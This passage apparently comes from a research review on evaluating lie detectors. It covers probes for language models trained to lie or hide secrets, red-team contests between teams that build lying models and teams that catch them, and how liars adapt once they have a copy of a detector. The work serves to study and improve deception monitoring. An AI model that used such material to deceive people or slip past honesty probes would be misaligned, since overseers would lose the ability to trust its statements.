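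The new data should include new deceivers, games, languages and model families, preferably changing one at a time to help show why a detector fails. Cooney and colleagues found that three of their detectors did badly on models trained to hide the user's gender. They then used prompts to make ordinary models hide it. The "Did you lie?" probe improved to a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but the other two detectors stayed near chance. Training the models to lie therefore probably caused that probe's earlier failure, while the other two apparently couldn't detect this kind of secret at all.

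Tests in each new setting should also include new honest speakers. Someone working in a second language may sound uncertain when truthfully describing a working laptop, and a detector that treats uncertainty as a sign of lying would wrongly flag them. A detector could reasonably pass if it still beats the record alone in every new setting, with a false-alarm rate low enough for its intended use.

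The liars should then have a chance to adapt. Researchers can tell them which lies the detector caught, pay them for those it missed, and let them try again. They should get as many attempts as real liars could make, which is far more if real liars have a copy of the detector. Cooney and colleagues describe contests in which one team builds lying models and another tries to catch them without too many false alarms, but their own experiments did not test detectors this way.

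The detector passes if its hit rate levels off while still high enough for its intended use. Suppose the hit rate falls from 90% to 40% once liars have adapted, while the false alarm rate stays at 10%. If 2% of the people tested are lying, the share of accusations that are correct falls from 16% to less than 8%.

### Whether acting on the verdicts pays

Suppose that trusting an honest partner gains G, trusting a cheat loses L, and refusing to deal gains nothing. If p is the probability that the partner is honest, trusting pays on average when:

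p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (L + G)

If G is 2 and L is 6, the buyer should trust a partner who is more than 75% likely to be honest. At 80%, trusting gains 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 on average. At 70%, it loses 0.4.

The buyer therefore needs calibrated probabilities. If the detector gives each person in a group a 30% chance of cheating, about 30% of them should turn out to cheat. In WOLF, players' suspicion averaged about 52%, although speakers labeled around 70% of their own statements deceptive. If those labels are right, which is rather doubtful, the players weren't suspicious enough.

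Agarwal and colleagues' measures include the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a cheat as 1 and an honest partner as 0. Lower scores are better. If a fifth of partners cheat, someone who says "20%" about everybody is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, but can't tell cheats from honest partners. A useful detector has to score below 0.16 on the same group.

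A detector also has to be calibrated for the setting where the buyer uses it. In the earlier Werewolf example, the detector's accusations were right 60% of the time in the game but only about 12% of the time in a market with few cheats. A seller it accuses in that market is about 88% likely to be honest, so the buyer should trust them, but would refuse if the detector still reported a 60% chance of cheating.

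Refusing honest partners is expensive, though the loss is easy to overlook. Here are the results of several policies for 100 partners, 20 of them cheats, when G is 2 and L is 6:

| Policy | Honest partners refused | Cheats trusted | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everyone | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Trust nobody | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow an average human judge | 31 | 10 | 35 |
| Follow Judge A | 32 | 8 | 48 |
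| Follow Judge B | 12 | 14 | 52 |
| Follow a perfect detector | 0 | 0 | 160 |

The average human judge, with the hit and false-alarm rates that Bond and DePaulo found, scores lower than someone who trusts everyone. The judge saves 57 points by avoiding about ten cheats but loses 62 by refusing 31 honest partners. Judge B catches half as many cheats as Judge A but scores higher because B refuses far fewer honest people.

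Even the detector with 90% hits and 10% false alarms can earn less than trusting everyone. With the same stakes but only 2% cheats, following the detector earns 175 points per 100 partners, while trusting everyone earns 184. About 84% of the partners it flags are honest, and trusting a partner is worthwhile when the chance of honesty is above 75%. Refusing the flagged partners would be better only if trusting a cheat lost about 11 points or more.

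A detector should therefore pass only if using it yields a higher payoff than either trusting everyone or trusting nobody, at realistic stakes and base rates. To measure that payoff, the buyer has to do business with a random sample of the partners the detector rejected, because otherwise nobody will know how many of them were honest. The trial should include the person who will act on the verdicts. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement reduced the accuracy of an accurate detector, and others in which people relied on the software too much.

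The accuracy a detector needs also depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using one as one of many tools for finding problems, where moderate accuracy is enough, and using it to establish with high confidence what a model believes.

### Which requirements existing studies meet

None of the main kinds of study has yet met all six requirements. Pooling experiments has largely solved the problem of sample size, but few studies measure what happens when someone acts on a detector's verdicts.

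| Kind of study | Labels | Base rate | Sample size | Source of success | Transfer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging statements | Partly: many lies unverified | No: usually half lies | Yes, when pooled | Yes: judges see no records | Partly: new speakers, but no time to adapt | No: mainly accuracy |
| People predicting cooperation | Yes: actual choices | Partly: natural rates, but in artificial games | Partly: 1,368 predictions in six pooled experiments | Partly: some tests isolate manner | Partly: new partners, but no time to adapt | Partly: some decisions involve money |
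| Software judging human statements | Partly: about an eighth of reports use verifiable labels | Partly: some uneven datasets | Yes, when pooled | Partly: authorship can give lies away | Partly: a quarter of models face new datasets | No: mainly accuracy |
| Language models in deduction games | Partly: true roles, but doubtful labels for lies | No: every game has deceivers | Partly: key tests use 20 to 100 games | Partly: little separation of wording from votes | Partly: new opponents, but not new games | Partly: win rates |
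| Probes for lying models | Partly: some studies check beliefs | Partly: some limit false alarms to 1% | Yes: often thousands of answers | Partly: many fail the controls | Partly: often weak on new kinds of lie | No: mainly detection scores |
| Lie detectors used in training | Partly: known facts, but software grades new answers | No: equal numbers of lies and truths | Yes: 65,000 paired examples | Partly: same prompts, but obedience misleads the probe | Partly: liars adapt, but new data cause false alarms | Partly: effect on the model's honesty |
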